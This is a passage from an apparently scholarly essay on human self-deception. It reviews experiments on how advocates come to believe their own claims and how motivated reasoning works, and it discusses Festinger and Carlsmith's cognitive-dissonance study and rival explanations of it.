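Schwardmann and van der Weele object that such correlations cannot show that confidence caused the high ratings. People might, for example, become confident because others think well of them. Lamba and Nityananda reply that the students hardly knew one another and never saw their classmates' predictions. This answers the objection well for the first week but less well for the sixth, because by then the students had had plenty of chances to notice what others thought of them.

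The researchers' measure of self-deception is a bigger problem. In the first week, neither the students' own predictions nor their classmates' had any real relationship to the grades they received. A single assignment is also a poor guide to ability. Suppose an able student speaks well in the tutorial, and she and her classmates all expect her to get an A. If she has a bad week and gets a C, the researchers would count her as self-deceived and her classmates as deceived, although everyone made a sensible guess. The students also were not trying to persuade anyone, because they did not know during the tutorial that a study would follow.

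A tendency towards self-deception may even be a handicap when people have to tell actual lies. Wright, Berry and colleagues (2015), in *Good Liars Are Neither ‘Dark’ Nor Self-Deceptive*, had people lie to one another in groups and judge who was lying. Those who scored as more self-deceptive on a personality measure were generally less credible and less confident when they lied. This counts against the simpler idea that self-deceptive people are better liars in general, but it doesn't refute Trivers, because people who often fool themselves may still know that a lie they tell in an experiment is false.

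### Choosing what to look at

The Munich experiment shows that private confidence can shift before a person has said anything, but not how. Trivers and von Hippel suspected that people who need to persuade stop looking for evidence once they have found some that supports their case, and tested this with the psychologist Megan Smith.

Smith, Trivers and von Hippel (2017), in *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion*, offered people money for writing persuasively about a stranger. According to Scientific American, 306 online participants watched short videos of a fictional man called Mark. He did kind things in some videos, such as returning a wallet, and unpleasant things in others, such as punching a friend. Some participants had to present Mark as likeable, some had to present him as unlikeable, and the rest had to give whatever impression they formed. Some people saw mostly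 kind videos first, while others saw mostly unpleasant ones first. Everyone could stop watching at any break between videos.

People who had to portray Mark as likeable stopped sooner when the kind videos came first. They also ended up with a better opinion of him, and other participants found their essays more convincing. The pattern was reversed among those who had to portray him as unlikeable.

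Stopping early is a sensible way to prepare a one-sided essay, but it is a mistake to treat the videos already watched as a fair sample. Even so, a writer who has watched only videos of Mark being kind has no strong evidence that he is unpleasant, so this case does not meet Mele's condition about contrary evidence. It does fit von Hippel and Trivers's broader definition, as does the case of the dealer who avoids watching his horse trot.

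The evidence linking belief to persuasion is weaker here than in the Munich interviews, because someone who has watched several videos of Mark being kind has both a better opinion of him and more good material for an essay. Readers may have responded to the stories about the wallet and the recycling rather than to the writer's sincerity.

In *Strategically delusional*, Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2019) studied a similar choice of evidence when people judged themselves. They recruited 600 people online, and later 100 students for a laboratory version. After a test of 30 general-knowledge questions, half the participants wrote an essay to convince reviewers that they had done well, then estimated their own score and rank. The other half made their estimates first, before learning that they would have to write an essay. Both tasks carried bonuses, including one for the most accurate estimates.

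Online, people who wrote the essay first thought they had answered 23.2 questions correctly, compared with 22.5 for those who estimated first. Both groups actually scored just under 24, so both underestimated their scores, but those who had first written an essay to impress somebody were closer. They were less accurate about their rank. Their estimates of the share of participants they had beaten were 23 percentage points too high, compared with 19 for the others.

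The order of the tasks makes these results harder to interpret. The Munich contestants reported their beliefs before claiming anything, but Soldà and colleagues' essay writers reported theirs afterwards, so they may have changed their minds because they had made the claim rather than because they expected to make it.

Some participants could check their answers to ten questions of their choice. Online, 80% of the answers that the essay-first group checked were correct, against 67% for the people who aimed at accuracy. The essay-first group did about as well on the questions it checked as it did overall, so it does not appear to have sought flattering feedback. The difference arose because the other group checked questions on which they had done worse than usual, presumably the ones they were unsure about. In the laboratory, the essay writers did choose flattering feedback, which was 12 points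 better than their overall performance. Soldà and colleagues had also predicted that more freedom to choose feedback would produce a larger shift in belief, but they found no clear evidence that it did.

Online reviewers gave the essay-first group scores about half a question higher. The researchers attributed this kind of gain to the writers' confidence, assuming that writing the essay first affected reviewers in no other way. They admit this assumption is restrictive. People who estimate their score before writing might write a more candid essay simply because they have just tried to be accurate. In the abstract of the published article, Soldà and colleagues call the evidence that confidence made people more persuasive only "suggestive".

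### Debaters who argue a random side

Competitive debaters care a great deal about the outcome of their debates and must argue whichever side they draw. Laboratory volunteers may care less and may have little practice at arguing for a living or for a prize. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions, two in person and two online. The debaters argued about 19 motions. In each round they learned the motion and their side, then had 15 minutes to prepare.

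Just before the debate, the debaters answered questions about facts that would help one side. For a motion regretting that the EU had introduced freedom of movement, they estimated how likely it was that more than 35% of Britons in a 2018 survey thought the Schengen area, Europe's passport-free travel zone, had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. They also estimated the chance that the side proposing the motion would win most of the other debates taking place at the same time. This question left out their own debate, so it measured confidence in the case rather than in their own skill. Accurate answers improved their chance of winning a cash prize.

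After 15 minutes of preparation, the two sides' beliefs about the facts differed by 7 percentage points, and their estimates of the proposers' chances differed by 6. In both cases, people favoured the side they had to argue. Because these are gaps between opponents, a typical debater probably moved only about half as far. At the online competitions, judges who had no side to argue gave answers between those of the two teams. The shift per person was therefore probably smaller than the 6 points in the Munich experiments, which compared people who expected to persuade with people who did not.

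An hour of debate did not narrow the gap between the two sides' beliefs by a statistically significant amount. Afterwards, the gap was 5 points on the facts and 8 on the proposers' chances. The debaters had been listening, since at the online competitions they could name an average of 3.5 arguments for the other side after the debate, up from 2.8 before it. They also conceded a little more of the argument to their opponents, which suggests that they were not just refusing to admit defeat. On the second day of the online competitions, the gap in factual beliefs was still about 80% of its size straight after the debates.

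At the online competitions, the researchers also varied the prize, so that some accurate answers could win €5 and others €50. The larger prize made no clear difference to beliefs about facts. It reduced the gap in predictions of who would win from about 9 points to 5, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance. Even the €50 prize gave debaters little reason to correct a small bias, because overstating a probability by 5 points would lose them only about 12 cents on average if the researchers picked that answer for payment.

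Debaters also split as much as €10 between a neutral charity and one whose cause matched one side of the motion. The side they had to argue made almost no difference to the split before the debate and a small difference afterwards. So 15 minutes of advocacy could change what people thought was true without clearly changing which causes they would support.

More experienced debaters showed less bias on factual questions, with a gap of about 4 points compared with 10 among the less experienced. But experience made no clear difference to the bias in predictions of who would win the other debates. The judges at the online competitions, who know debating well, expected the bias. They overestimated its size for factual beliefs by about a third, and their estimate for predictions of who would win was very close. If audiences in general expected advocates to convince themselves, sincerity would be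 less useful for persuading them.

Schwardmann and colleagues calculate that their effects were about a fifth as large as the average effect in seven earlier laboratory studies. They suggest that laboratory researchers may choose topics on which opinion moves easily, and that journals may prefer to publish large effects. They knew of only one exact replication, which repeated an experiment on bargaining over a legal dispute and found effects about half as large as the original's.

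Debaters whose beliefs happened to match the side they drew also received higher scores from the judges. This is consistent with the idea that belief helps people persuade. But these debaters had probably also read and thought more about the arguments for their side, which would likely have improved their speeches even if belief itself did not make them more persuasive.

### Speakers who already know the truth

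In the experiments that gave people a reason to persuade others, they were usually unsure of the truth at the start, and none of them set out to defend a claim they had just seen to be false. The Munich contestants did not know how they ranked, and the people writing about Mark started with no opinion of him. Debaters often had to guess survey figures.

The shifts were small, so they could change the minds only of people who were already close to believing. If belief means being more than 50% sure, a 6-point shift could turn someone who is 47% sure into a believer, but not a horse dealer who has watched the animal limp and gives it a 5% chance of being sound. Repeated sales might still convince him if each one made him a little surer, but none of these experiments followed people through repeated deceptions.

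A 2017 experiment on financial advice by Chen and Gesche, which Schwardmann and colleagues include in their comparison, comes closer to the situation of a dishonest seller. Some of the 99 participants earned a commission for recommending a particular investment. The commission made advisers about 17 percentage points more likely to choose the same investment for themselves, which suggests that some of them believed their own advice. But they may have had no settled opinion of the investment before they heard about the commission, so they may not have had to change their minds.

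The evidence that an audience changes belief counts against one version of the by-product account, in which people deceive themselves just as much when they have nobody to persuade. But another version can explain the results. Anyone preparing to argue a case has to think of points in its favour. If people judge a claim by the reasons that come to mind, and don't allow for having looked only for reasons on one side, preparation will change their beliefs even if natural selection never favoured self-deception. Schwardmann and colleagues found some support for this among the debaters, whose beliefs shifted partly because they thought of more arguments for their own side.

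To separate the two accounts, researchers could have all participants prepare the same one-sided case and tell only some of them they will have to present it. They could also vary how good the audience is at catching liars and tell the speakers. The Munich contestants didn't know the employers had been taught about lie detection, so their confidence could not have responded to it. If speakers became more convinced when they expected an audience that was better at catching liars, that would be hard to explain as a side effect of preparing arguments.

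Even that result would not show that the tendency evolved to help people deceive others, because people can learn from experience that confidence helps and how to build it up before an interview. To show that the tendency evolved for this purpose, researchers would also need evidence that people inherit it and that its benefits to our ancestors outweighed the harm from false beliefs.

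## Motivated reasoning

The debaters who came to favour the side they had drawn were showing what psychologists call motivated reasoning, which means searching for and weighing evidence in ways that favour a conclusion one wants to reach. The evolutionary theory offers a possible explanation of why people do this, while researchers who study motivated reasoning investigate how it works.

Much of this research starts from *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, a 1990 review article by the psychologist Ziva Kunda. In the 1970s, critics had argued that people who reach flattering conclusions may simply be reasoning from what they already expect. Kunda replied that wishes do matter, but that they act through ordinary thinking, by influencing which memories, beliefs and rules of inference a person brings to a question.

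### Wanting the truth and wanting a particular answer

Kunda distinguished accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer, whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer. A juror and the defendant's mother may both think hard about the same testimony, but the juror will use whatever methods of reasoning seem best, while the mother will use those most likely to clear her son.

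Experimenters usually create an accuracy goal by making mistakes matter more, for example by telling people they will have to justify their judgements. People who expect this rely less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. But in experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, the warning helped only if people heard it before they saw the evidence. So paying liars for an accurate estimate after they have made their case probably comes too late to undo a slanted reading of the evidence.

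Kunda suspected that people who want both to be accurate and to reach a particular answer may end up more biased than people who only want the answer, because their extra effort produces better justifications for it. Nobody had properly tested this when she wrote.

Kunda also argued that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can find a justification that they think would persuade a neutral observer. They feel objective because they don't notice that they have used only part of what they know. In a 1990 experiment, Rasyid Sanitioso, Kunda and Geoffrey Fong led some people to think that extraversion was an advantage and others to think that introversion was. Both extraverts and introverts described themselves as more extraverted when they thought extraversion was an advantage. But the extraverts still rated themselves as much more extraverted than the introverts did, whichever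 trait seemed desirable.

Having too little information can also hinder motivated reasoning. People usually come to like someone they expect to date. But Allen Omoto and Eugene Borgida found no such effect among white men who expected to date a white woman and knew little about her beyond her taste in things like food and colours. Kunda thought the men had nothing on which to base a favourable impression. If she was right, liars may find it easier to believe an elaborate story full of true details than a bare assertion.

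### How a cover story could become a belief

Suppose a caterer forgets to order the fish for a wedding and tells the couple that his supplier failed to deliver it. He is lying, because he thinks he forgot. But he only dimly remembers that busy week, and he badly wants the supplier to be at fault.

His wish may first affect which question he asks himself. "Is this supplier unreliable?" is a more comfortable question than "Did I send the order?" People who test an idea tend to look for cases that fit it. In a 1979 experiment by Mark Snyder and Nancy Cantor, people read a detailed account of someone's behaviour and returned days later to judge whether that person suited a particular job. They tended to report facts that made the person seem extraverted if the job required an extravert, and introverted if it required an introvert, though they had no apparent stake in the answer. Kunda therefore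 raised the possibility that a wish only prompts the convenient question, and that ordinary habits of thought then lead to the convenient answer.

The question then affects where the caterer looks for evidence. He goes through old delivery notes, which might show that the supplier has been late before, but doesn't check his sent emails. His memory may be selective in the same way. Sanitioso and colleagues found that people who had come to see introversion as desirable were quicker to recall times when they had behaved like introverts. In other experiments, people who had just heard that brushing their teeth or drinking coffee was unhealthy reported having done it less often. Kunda pointed out that they may have inferred their past behavior from their new attitude, without searching their memories selectively. The caterer might likewise reason that he is a careful man, so he must have sent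 the order.

People's wishes also affect when they stop looking for evidence. In 1992, Peter Ditto and David Lopez told students they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each student put saliva on a test strip and watched for it to turn green. Half had heard that green meant they had the deficiency, and half that it meant they were healthy. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour, so the same result was good news for one group and bad news for the other. Students who got bad news waited almost 30 seconds longer before accepting that the test was finished. About half of them rechecked the result, compared with fewer than a fifth of those who got good news. The psychologist Dan Gilbert described the experiment in a newspaper article quoted in Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*.

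Kunda had criticised an earlier experiment of this kind because students generally expect to be healthy. Bad news about their health is therefore surprising as well as unwelcome, and it is sensible to double-check a surprising result. Ditto and Lopez found a similar pattern when people judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards with information about him. If they disliked him, they "turned over a few cards, shrugged and called it a day", as Gilbert put it in an article that Decision Science News quotes. The caterer likewise stops looking through his folder once he finds one late delivery in March.

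People hold unwelcome evidence to a stricter standard. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich described this as asking "Can I believe this?" of claims they like and "Must I believe this?" of claims they dislike. In a 1987 experiment by Kunda, people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little. This difference did not appear among men, who had presumably heard the same things about caffeine, or among women when the article described the risks as minor.

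People can also choose a rule of inference to suit their purpose. Zvi Ginossar and Yaacov Trope gave people a puzzle about a hit-and-run accident in which a witness says that the cab was green. People usually ignore how common green cabs are in the city. When Ginossar and Trope asked them to answer as the green cab company's lawyer, they took it into account and judged the cab much less likely to be green if green cabs were rare. Probability theory requires taking this into account, so motivated reasoning does not always involve bad arguments. For example, if the supplier has no record of the order, the caterer can truthfully say that computer systems sometimes lose orders.

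The caterer now has several true facts that support his story. If he comes to think the story is more likely true than not, he believes his lie. He has also deceived himself in Mele's sense, as long as the evidence he has still points the other way. Kunda's account also implies that he will fail to convince himself if the truth is too plain. If he opens his drafts folder and sees the unsent order, he will have great difficulty blaming the supplier.

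Telling people to be fair seems to do little to reduce bias in how they judge evidence. Charles Lord and colleagues found in 1984 that people urged to be objective still judged unwelcome research more harshly. Asking people how they would have judged a study with the opposite result prevented this. That fits the idea that much of the bias comes from considering only one possible result.

### Learning one's side early or late

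The steps in the caterer's story are plausible, but experiments usually isolate only one or two. A simpler way to test whether wishes distort how people read evidence is to give everyone the same evidence and vary when they learn which conclusion would suit them.

In 1995, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer gave pairs of students the papers from a lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. One student played the injured plaintiff, who was suing for $100,000, and the other played the defendant. Before negotiating, each privately predicted how much a judge would award, with a small bonus for coming close. When students knew their roles before reading the papers, the two sides' predictions were about $18,600 apart on average, and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their roles afterwards, the predictions were about $6,900 apart,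 and 6% failed to settle.

All the students knew their roles and had read the same papers by the time they made their predictions, so the extra disagreement must have come from reading the papers with a role in mind. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) attributed the bias to selective evaluation of information. In a follow-up, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1998) had some pairs of students list the weaknesses in their own cases before negotiating. Only 4% of those pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others.

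In *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (2019), the economists Svenja Hippel and Sven Hoeppner repeated the 1995 experiment on computers. They again found fewer settlements when people knew their roles before reading, but the effect was much smaller. In one of their analyses, the combined evidence fitted no effect better than a real one. They still called the replication successful because most of the results pointed in the original direction, but that verdict is generous. The replication gives some reason to think the bias exists, but the original figures probably overstate it.

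In *Bribing the Self* (2020), Uri Gneezy, Silvia Saccardo, Marta Serra-Garcia and Roel van Veldhuizen asked people to recommend one of two investments to a client, and paid them a commission if they recommended a particular one. Advisers who learned of the commission before judging the investments gave more biased advice than those who learned of it afterwards. Both groups knew about the commission when they gave their advice, so greed alone can't explain the difference. Advisers who had already decided that the other investment was better would have had to lie knowingly to earn the commission, while those who knew about it from the start could persuade themselves that the investment with the commission was also the better one. This is an inference from the advisers' recommendations, which may differ from what they privately believed.

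In both experiments, people were harder to sway once they had formed an opinion, and liars already have one about whether their claim is true. Motivated reasoning may therefore do more to keep people from having to lie than to make liars believe their own lies.

In 2011 experiments, Zoë Chance, Michael Norton, Francesca Gino and Dan Ariely gave some participants a test with the answers printed on the page. These participants cheated, scoring higher than those without the answers, and then predicted their scores on a second test that had no answer key. They expected to keep doing well but did no better than the others, and their predictions stayed too high even when overestimating cost them money. National Geographic's *People don’t know when they’re lying to themselves* concluded that people know they are sometimes dishonest, but don't realise how thoroughly they can fool themselves about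 it.

There are reasons to give these experiments less weight than the others. Data Colada, a blog that investigates research data, has challenged the data in a 2012 article by Gino, Ariely and others. A later post on the blog, *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2026), concluded that someone had tampered with the data behind a 2002 article that Ariely co-wrote. Ariely said his records were not enough to answer the questions it raised. Neither case concerns the 2011 experiments. For a 2015 follow-up, the other three researchers told Many Co-Authors, a project that records where data came from, that Gino had not been involved in collecting the data. That is reassuring about the follow-up but is not an independent replication of the 2011 work.

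Even if the results are sound, they can be explained without motivated reasoning. The cheaters may have overestimated how much they knew because the answers seemed obvious once they had seen them. Someone who reads that the capital of Australia is Canberra, for example, may honestly feel that they would have got it right.

### What people gain from a belief

Economists traditionally treat beliefs as tools for making decisions, and accurate beliefs should work best. Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole argue that people also value beliefs for the comfort and motivation they bring. In their view, people weigh these benefits against the harm of being wrong, though not necessarily consciously. The caterer gains peace of mind by blaming the supplier, but he will be worse off if he fires a reliable supplier and keeps forgetting orders.

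Bénabou and Tirole also asked how a rational person could manage to hold a flattering belief. One way is to forget bad news selectively. Let *q* be the chance that there is no bad news and *f* the chance that a person forgets bad news when it comes. A person who remembers no bad news, and who allows for this forgetfulness, should put the chance that there really was none at:

*q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*f*)

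Suppose half of a dealer's horses are sound and he forgets half of the faults he finds. If he can recall nothing wrong with a horse, the chance that it is sound is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25), or 67%. That is higher than if he remembered a fault, but well short of certainty. If he forgot every fault, the chance would be only 50%, and he could learn nothing about the horse from his memory. To be fully deceived, he would also have to overlook his habit of forgetting.

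Their view implies that people should deceive themselves less when mistakes have worse consequences. The prizes in the debating experiments were too small to test this well.

The psychologist Fiery Cushman gave a different account of why people justify themselves in *Rationalization Is Rational* (2020). People rationalise when they do something and then work out beliefs and desires that would have made it sensible. They often go on to adopt those beliefs and desires. Cushman accepts that this gives a false picture of why they acted, but thinks it can still teach them something, because the habits, instincts and social customs that influence what people do often contain useful information that they can't put into words. A shopkeeper who keeps refusing credit to one customer, without knowing why, might conclude that the man is unreliable. If her reluctance came from many small signs she had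 half noticed, she has learned something true, and can now use it when deciding whether to hire him.

Treating one's own action as evidence works only if whatever caused the action was responding to something relevant. If a caterer blames his supplier to save his own reputation, his statement is no evidence that the supplier was at fault. If he later treats it as evidence, he is misapplying a method that often serves people well. Cushman's argument may help explain why people have this habit, but it does not make a liar's conclusion more reliable.

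### Whether the wish does any work

The main objection to research on motivated reasoning is that the same results can arise without any motivation. As Edwards and Smith (1996) noted, psychologists widely accept that people scrutinise arguments more closely when they conflict with existing beliefs. According to *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, scientists do the same with results that contradict their hypotheses, and it is debatable whether this is rational.

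Suppose a reader is 90% sure of a claim and comes across an article that denies it. She gives the source a 50% chance of being reliable. A reliable source would report the truth, while an unreliable one would deny the claim whether or not it was true. In 100 cases with these odds, the claim would be true in 90. A reliable source would confirm it in 45 of these, and an unreliable source would deny it in the other 45. In the remaining 10 cases, the claim would be false and every source would deny it, but only five of those sources would be reliable.

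The reader should therefore expect 55 denials. The claim is true in 45 of them, so after reading the article she should still be 82% sure of it. The source is reliable in only five of the 55, so her trust in it should fall to 9%. A second reader, who began with the same trust in the source but thought the claim only 10% likely, should still give the source a 47% chance of being reliable. Both readers reasoned correctly from their initial beliefs, though an observer might conclude that the first had dismissed the source to protect a belief she cherished.

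This explanation only partly accounts for the results of a well-known 1979 experiment, in which Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies, one finding that it deterred crime and one finding that it did not. People on both sides found more fault with the study they disagreed with, as the calculation would predict. But they also ended up further apart than before, which the calculation would not predict. If the first reader also read an equally strong article in favour of the claim, from a source that, if unreliable, would support the claim whether or not it was true, she should end up back at 90%. Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp showed in 2014 that it can be rational for people to move apart under more complicated assumptions.

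People can also make a mistake that looks like the correct reasoning, which is to count their doubts about a source twice. The first reader already took the article into account when she lowered her confidence to 82%. If she then uses the source's 9% chance of being reliable to weigh the same article again, starting from her original belief, she will arrive at 89%, and the article will have hardly changed her mind.

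The objection is less of a problem for explaining how liars change their minds. Its central point is that people reasonably hold on to what they already believe, and a liar starts out believing that the lie is false. If the caterer is 90% sure that he forgot the order, the supplier's denial only makes him surer. Something other than his prior belief must change his mind, though it need not be a wish. Like the debaters, he may have searched for evidence one-sidedly because he expected to have to defend his story.

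Researchers can rule out differences in prior belief by deciding at random what people want to be true. In one such experiment, William Klein and Kunda had students watch someone get a perfect score on a history quiz. Some students expected to have him as their partner in a history game, and others expected to play against him. Compared with future partners, future opponents rated him as worse at history, thought luck mattered more, and expected the average student to do better at the task. The lawsuit experiment also assigned roles at random, but it is a less clear case, because playing the plaintiff may draw a student's attention to the plaintiff's arguments even if the student doesn't care who wins.

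Researchers can't randomly assign people a political party, so they often show Democrats and Republicans the same study, with its conclusion reversed for a random half of them. People rate the study more highly when they like the conclusion. In 2020, Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argued that this design usually can't show whether people rate the study more highly because they want its conclusion to be true, since Democrats and Republicans also differ in what they already believe. In separate experiments, they compared how people changed their minds on political questions with how correct reasoning would have changed them. People who did better on a test of analytic thinking came closer to that standard, which counts against the popular idea that clever people are especially good at defending their side.

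Michael Thaler designed an experiment in *The Fake News Effect* (2024) to separate the effect of wishes from that of prior beliefs. He asked Americans about politically charged facts, such as crime figures, and had each person give a number that they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message saying that the true answer was higher or lower than their number, and judged whether it came from a source that was always right or one that was always wrong. Their prior beliefs gave them no reason to trust one message more than the other, but they tended to trust the one that suited their party. This is good evidence that wishes can bias judgement, though it does not show how much of the bias in earlier experiments came from wishes. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) still lists three basic questions about the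 subject as open.

Nobody seems to have used Thaler's method on people who have just told a lie, though it would suit them well. A horse dealer could privately name a price that he thinks the horse's value is equally likely to be above or below, once before his sales pitch and once after. If the price rose, his belief would have changed. If he also trusted a message that the horse was worth more than his price over a message that it was worth less, his wish for the horse to be valuable would be distorting how he judged new evidence.

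## Cognitive dissonance and statements one does not believe

The caterer who blamed his supplier wanted the story to be true because it would clear his name. Other liars have no such reason to want the lie to be true when they tell it, but the theory of cognitive dissonance, which the American psychologist Leon Festinger proposed in 1957, implies that telling it can give them one. According to Festinger, people feel discomfort, or dissonance, when their beliefs and actions conflict, and they can relieve it by changing one or the other. A liar cannot take back the lie, but can relieve the discomfort by deciding that it was true.

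### Why a small reward should change belief more

Suppose a hotel receptionist tells a guest that the room above the bar is quiet. She knows it is noisy, so her belief conflicts with what she said. But she may also have had good reasons for saying it, such as an order from the manager or a bonus for filling the room. Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, let *D* stand for everything in a person's mind that conflicts with the statement, and *C* for everything that fits with having made it. The amount of dissonance then depends on:

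*D* / (*D* + *C*)

In an example with invented numbers, the conflict counts for 4. If the receptionist's only reason for lying was a free coffee, which counts for 1, her dissonance is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. If she lied for a large bonus, which counts for 12, it is 4/(4 + 12), or 0.25. She can explain the lie to herself by the bonus, so she has less need to decide that the room is quiet. Nobody knows how to measure these weights, but the prediction doesn't depend on their exact values. The larger the reward for a lie, the less the liar's belief should change.

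The reward must still be large enough to persuade someone to lie, because a person who refuses has said nothing that conflicts with their beliefs. Belief should therefore change most when the reward is just large enough. Liars can also reduce dissonance in other ways, such as deciding that the lie was trivial or served a good cause, so the theory does not imply that every poorly rewarded liar will come to believe the lie.

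Many psychologists at the time expected larger rewards to change opinions more, since they thought rewards strengthened whatever they followed. Herbert Kelman predicted this in 1953 but found that larger rewards changed opinions less. But larger rewards had also persuaded more participants to make the statement, so his groups were no longer comparable.

### The $1 lie and the $20 lie

Festinger and Carlsmith tested the prediction on 71 male students at Stanford University. Each student spent half an hour repeatedly filling a tray with 12 spools and emptying it, using one hand. He then spent another half hour rotating 48 square pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter held a stopwatch and took notes, as if the student's performance were the point of the study.

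Afterwards the experimenter falsely explained that he was studying the effect of expectations, and that an assistant told some students beforehand that the tasks were enjoyable. Feigning embarrassment, he told students in the two paid groups that the assistant could not come that day, and offered them either $1 or $20 to fill in and to be on call in future. Each student who agreed then met a young woman who was supposedly the next participant but worked for the researchers. When the student praised the tasks, she replied that a friend had found them boring and had told her to get out of it. Most students assured her that the tasks were very interesting.

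The students then saw an interviewer who seemed to be working on a separate survey of the department's experiments. Their course instructor had urged them to be honest in these interviews, and the interviewer did not know which group each student was in. He asked them to rate how enjoyable the tasks had been, from −5 to +5. The control group did the same tasks and had the same interview but told no lie.

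With 20 students left in each group, the average rating was −0.45 in the control group, −0.05 among those paid $20, and +1.35 among those paid $1. The $1 group differed significantly from both others, while the $20 group hardly differed from the control group. The students' wish to take part in a similar experiment followed the same pattern, at −0.62, −0.25 and +1.20, but these differences were not statistically significant. The groups barely differed in how much they thought they had learned about their own abilities, as Festinger and Carlsmith had expected, since learning something would not have excused the lie.

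This result does not necessarily conflict with the idea that people deceive themselves more when they have more to gain. The students got their money before they spoke to the woman, and convincing her earned them nothing extra. If a horse dealer gets paid only when the buyer believes him, a larger commission gives him a better excuse for lying but also a stronger reason to sound sincere.

### Criticisms of the experiment

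The gap between the two paid groups was 1.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 2.7, so the effect could be large or close to zero.

Festinger and Carlsmith also left out 11 of the 71 students, seven from the $1 group and four from the $20 group. Five had become suspicious, and three had refused the job. Two had told the woman that the experiment was boring and that they had been hired to praise it, and one had demanded her phone number so that he could explain. Students who resist telling a lie, or rush to correct it, may be the least likely to believe it. If the missing students had rated the tasks as the control group did, including them would reduce the gap between the two groups to about 1 point, which would probably not be statistically significant.

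The psychologist Milton Rosenberg objected in 1965 that $20 was a suspiciously large sum for a few minutes' work. Students might have thought the researchers wanted to see whether money could sway them, and rated the tasks low to show that it could not. That is possible, though three of the five students who voiced suspicion were in the $1 group. Other critics suggested that people report a changed opinion to look consistent. The separate interview was a good precaution against this, since the interviewer supposedly knew nothing about the lie.

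The students may also not have firmly disbelieved what they said. The control group's average rating was just below neutral, so a typical student found the tasks only slightly dull. To help any student who wanted to persuade himself, the experimenter told everyone on the way to the interview that most people found the tasks quite interesting. The experiment therefore shows, at most, that people can talk themselves out of a mild opinion about their own enjoyment when somebody encourages them. This would be harder for the receptionist who hears the bar every night.

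### Rival explanations

Daryl Bem argued in the 1960s that the students' ratings could be explained without supposing that they felt any discomfort. According to his self-perception theory, people often work out their own attitudes much as an onlooker would, from what they do and the circumstances. An onlooker who hears a man praise a task for $1 will suppose that he liked it, but if the man was paid $20, the onlooker will suppose that he praised it for the money. Bem described the experiment to people who had not taken part, and their guesses about the students' attitudes followed the same pattern as the students' ratings.

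Bem and Festinger both predict that a smaller reward will change attitudes more, but only Festinger's theory requires people to feel bad. In 1974 Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper gave people an inactive pill before they wrote an essay against their own views. Those told that the pill would make them tense changed their attitudes much less, presumably because they blamed the pill for their unease. Bem's theory does not explain this, since it does not involve unease. But the study had only about ten people in each group.

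Cooper and Zanna, working with Russell Fazio, later proposed that each theory was right about different cases. People infer their attitudes from their behaviour when a statement is close to what they already think, and feel dissonance when it clearly contradicts what they think. If so, Bem's process might lead a salesman who slightly exaggerates to believe what he says, but not a receptionist who has told a flat lie.

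In 1984, Cooper and Fazio moved further from Festinger by arguing that inconsistency alone does not cause dissonance. They argued that people feel it when they think they are responsible for harm they could have foreseen. The receptionist should therefore have no reason to change her mind if the guest ignores her and books elsewhere. In a 1970 version of the dull-task experiment, Cooper and Stephen Worchel had found that students who lied for a small reward came to like the task more only if the listener seemed convinced. If that is right, successful lies are more likely than failed ones to become beliefs. Arendt thought so too, but for a different reason.

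Eddie Harmon-Jones and colleagues challenged this view in 1996. In one experiment, people tasted an unpleasant drink, wrote that they liked it and threw the paper away. Those who had felt free to refuse rated the drink more favourably, although the statement could not have misled anyone because nobody had read it. Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues describe in *Cognitive Dissonance* how researchers reconsidered most of the conditions they had added to Festinger's theory but kept free choice central to it.

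Claude Steele thought that lying troubles people because it threatens their view of themselves as decent and sensible, and that they can restore this view without coming to believe the lie. In 1983, he and Thomas Liu found that people who wrote against their own opinion changed their attitude less if they then had a chance to express a value that mattered to them. On this account, a receptionist who lies to guests might not come to believe her lies if volunteering at a hospice lets her still see herself as decent.

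The remaining explanation is that people persuade themselves with the arguments they produce. In the 1950s Irving Janis and Bert King had people argue for a view they did not hold. People who improvised a speech changed their opinion more than those who read out a prepared one or only listened. If thinking up arguments causes the change, a receptionist who only nods when the guest asks whether the room is quiet should be unaffected. If she describes its thick walls and heavy curtains, she may convince herself that it is quiet, regardless of her pay.

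Festinger and Carlsmith anticipated this explanation and secretly recorded the students' conversations with the woman. Two raters, who did not know how much each student had been paid, scored how strongly and convincingly he had praised the tasks and how long he had talked about them. The $20 group scored slightly higher on all five measures, so the $1 group had not changed their opinion by arguing harder. The recordings could not capture students' unspoken thoughts, but they make self-persuasion an unlikely explanation for the difference in opinion between the groups.

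### The 2024 replication

From the late 1960s, researchers mostly stopped varying payment and instead varied people's freedom to refuse. In this procedure, called induced compliance, students typically write an essay in favour of something they oppose, such as higher tuition fees. The experimenter tells some students that they are free to decline and simply instructs the others to write. Those who feel free to decline cannot blame the experimenter for what they wrote, so they should feel more dissonance and change their attitude more.

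Whether people were free to refuse helps separate the explanations. Bem's theory also predicts that this freedom will matter, because an onlooker learns little from what people do under orders. So does Cooper and Fazio's, because it requires people to feel responsible. But people should find an argument they thought up themselves about as persuasive whether they volunteered or followed an instruction.

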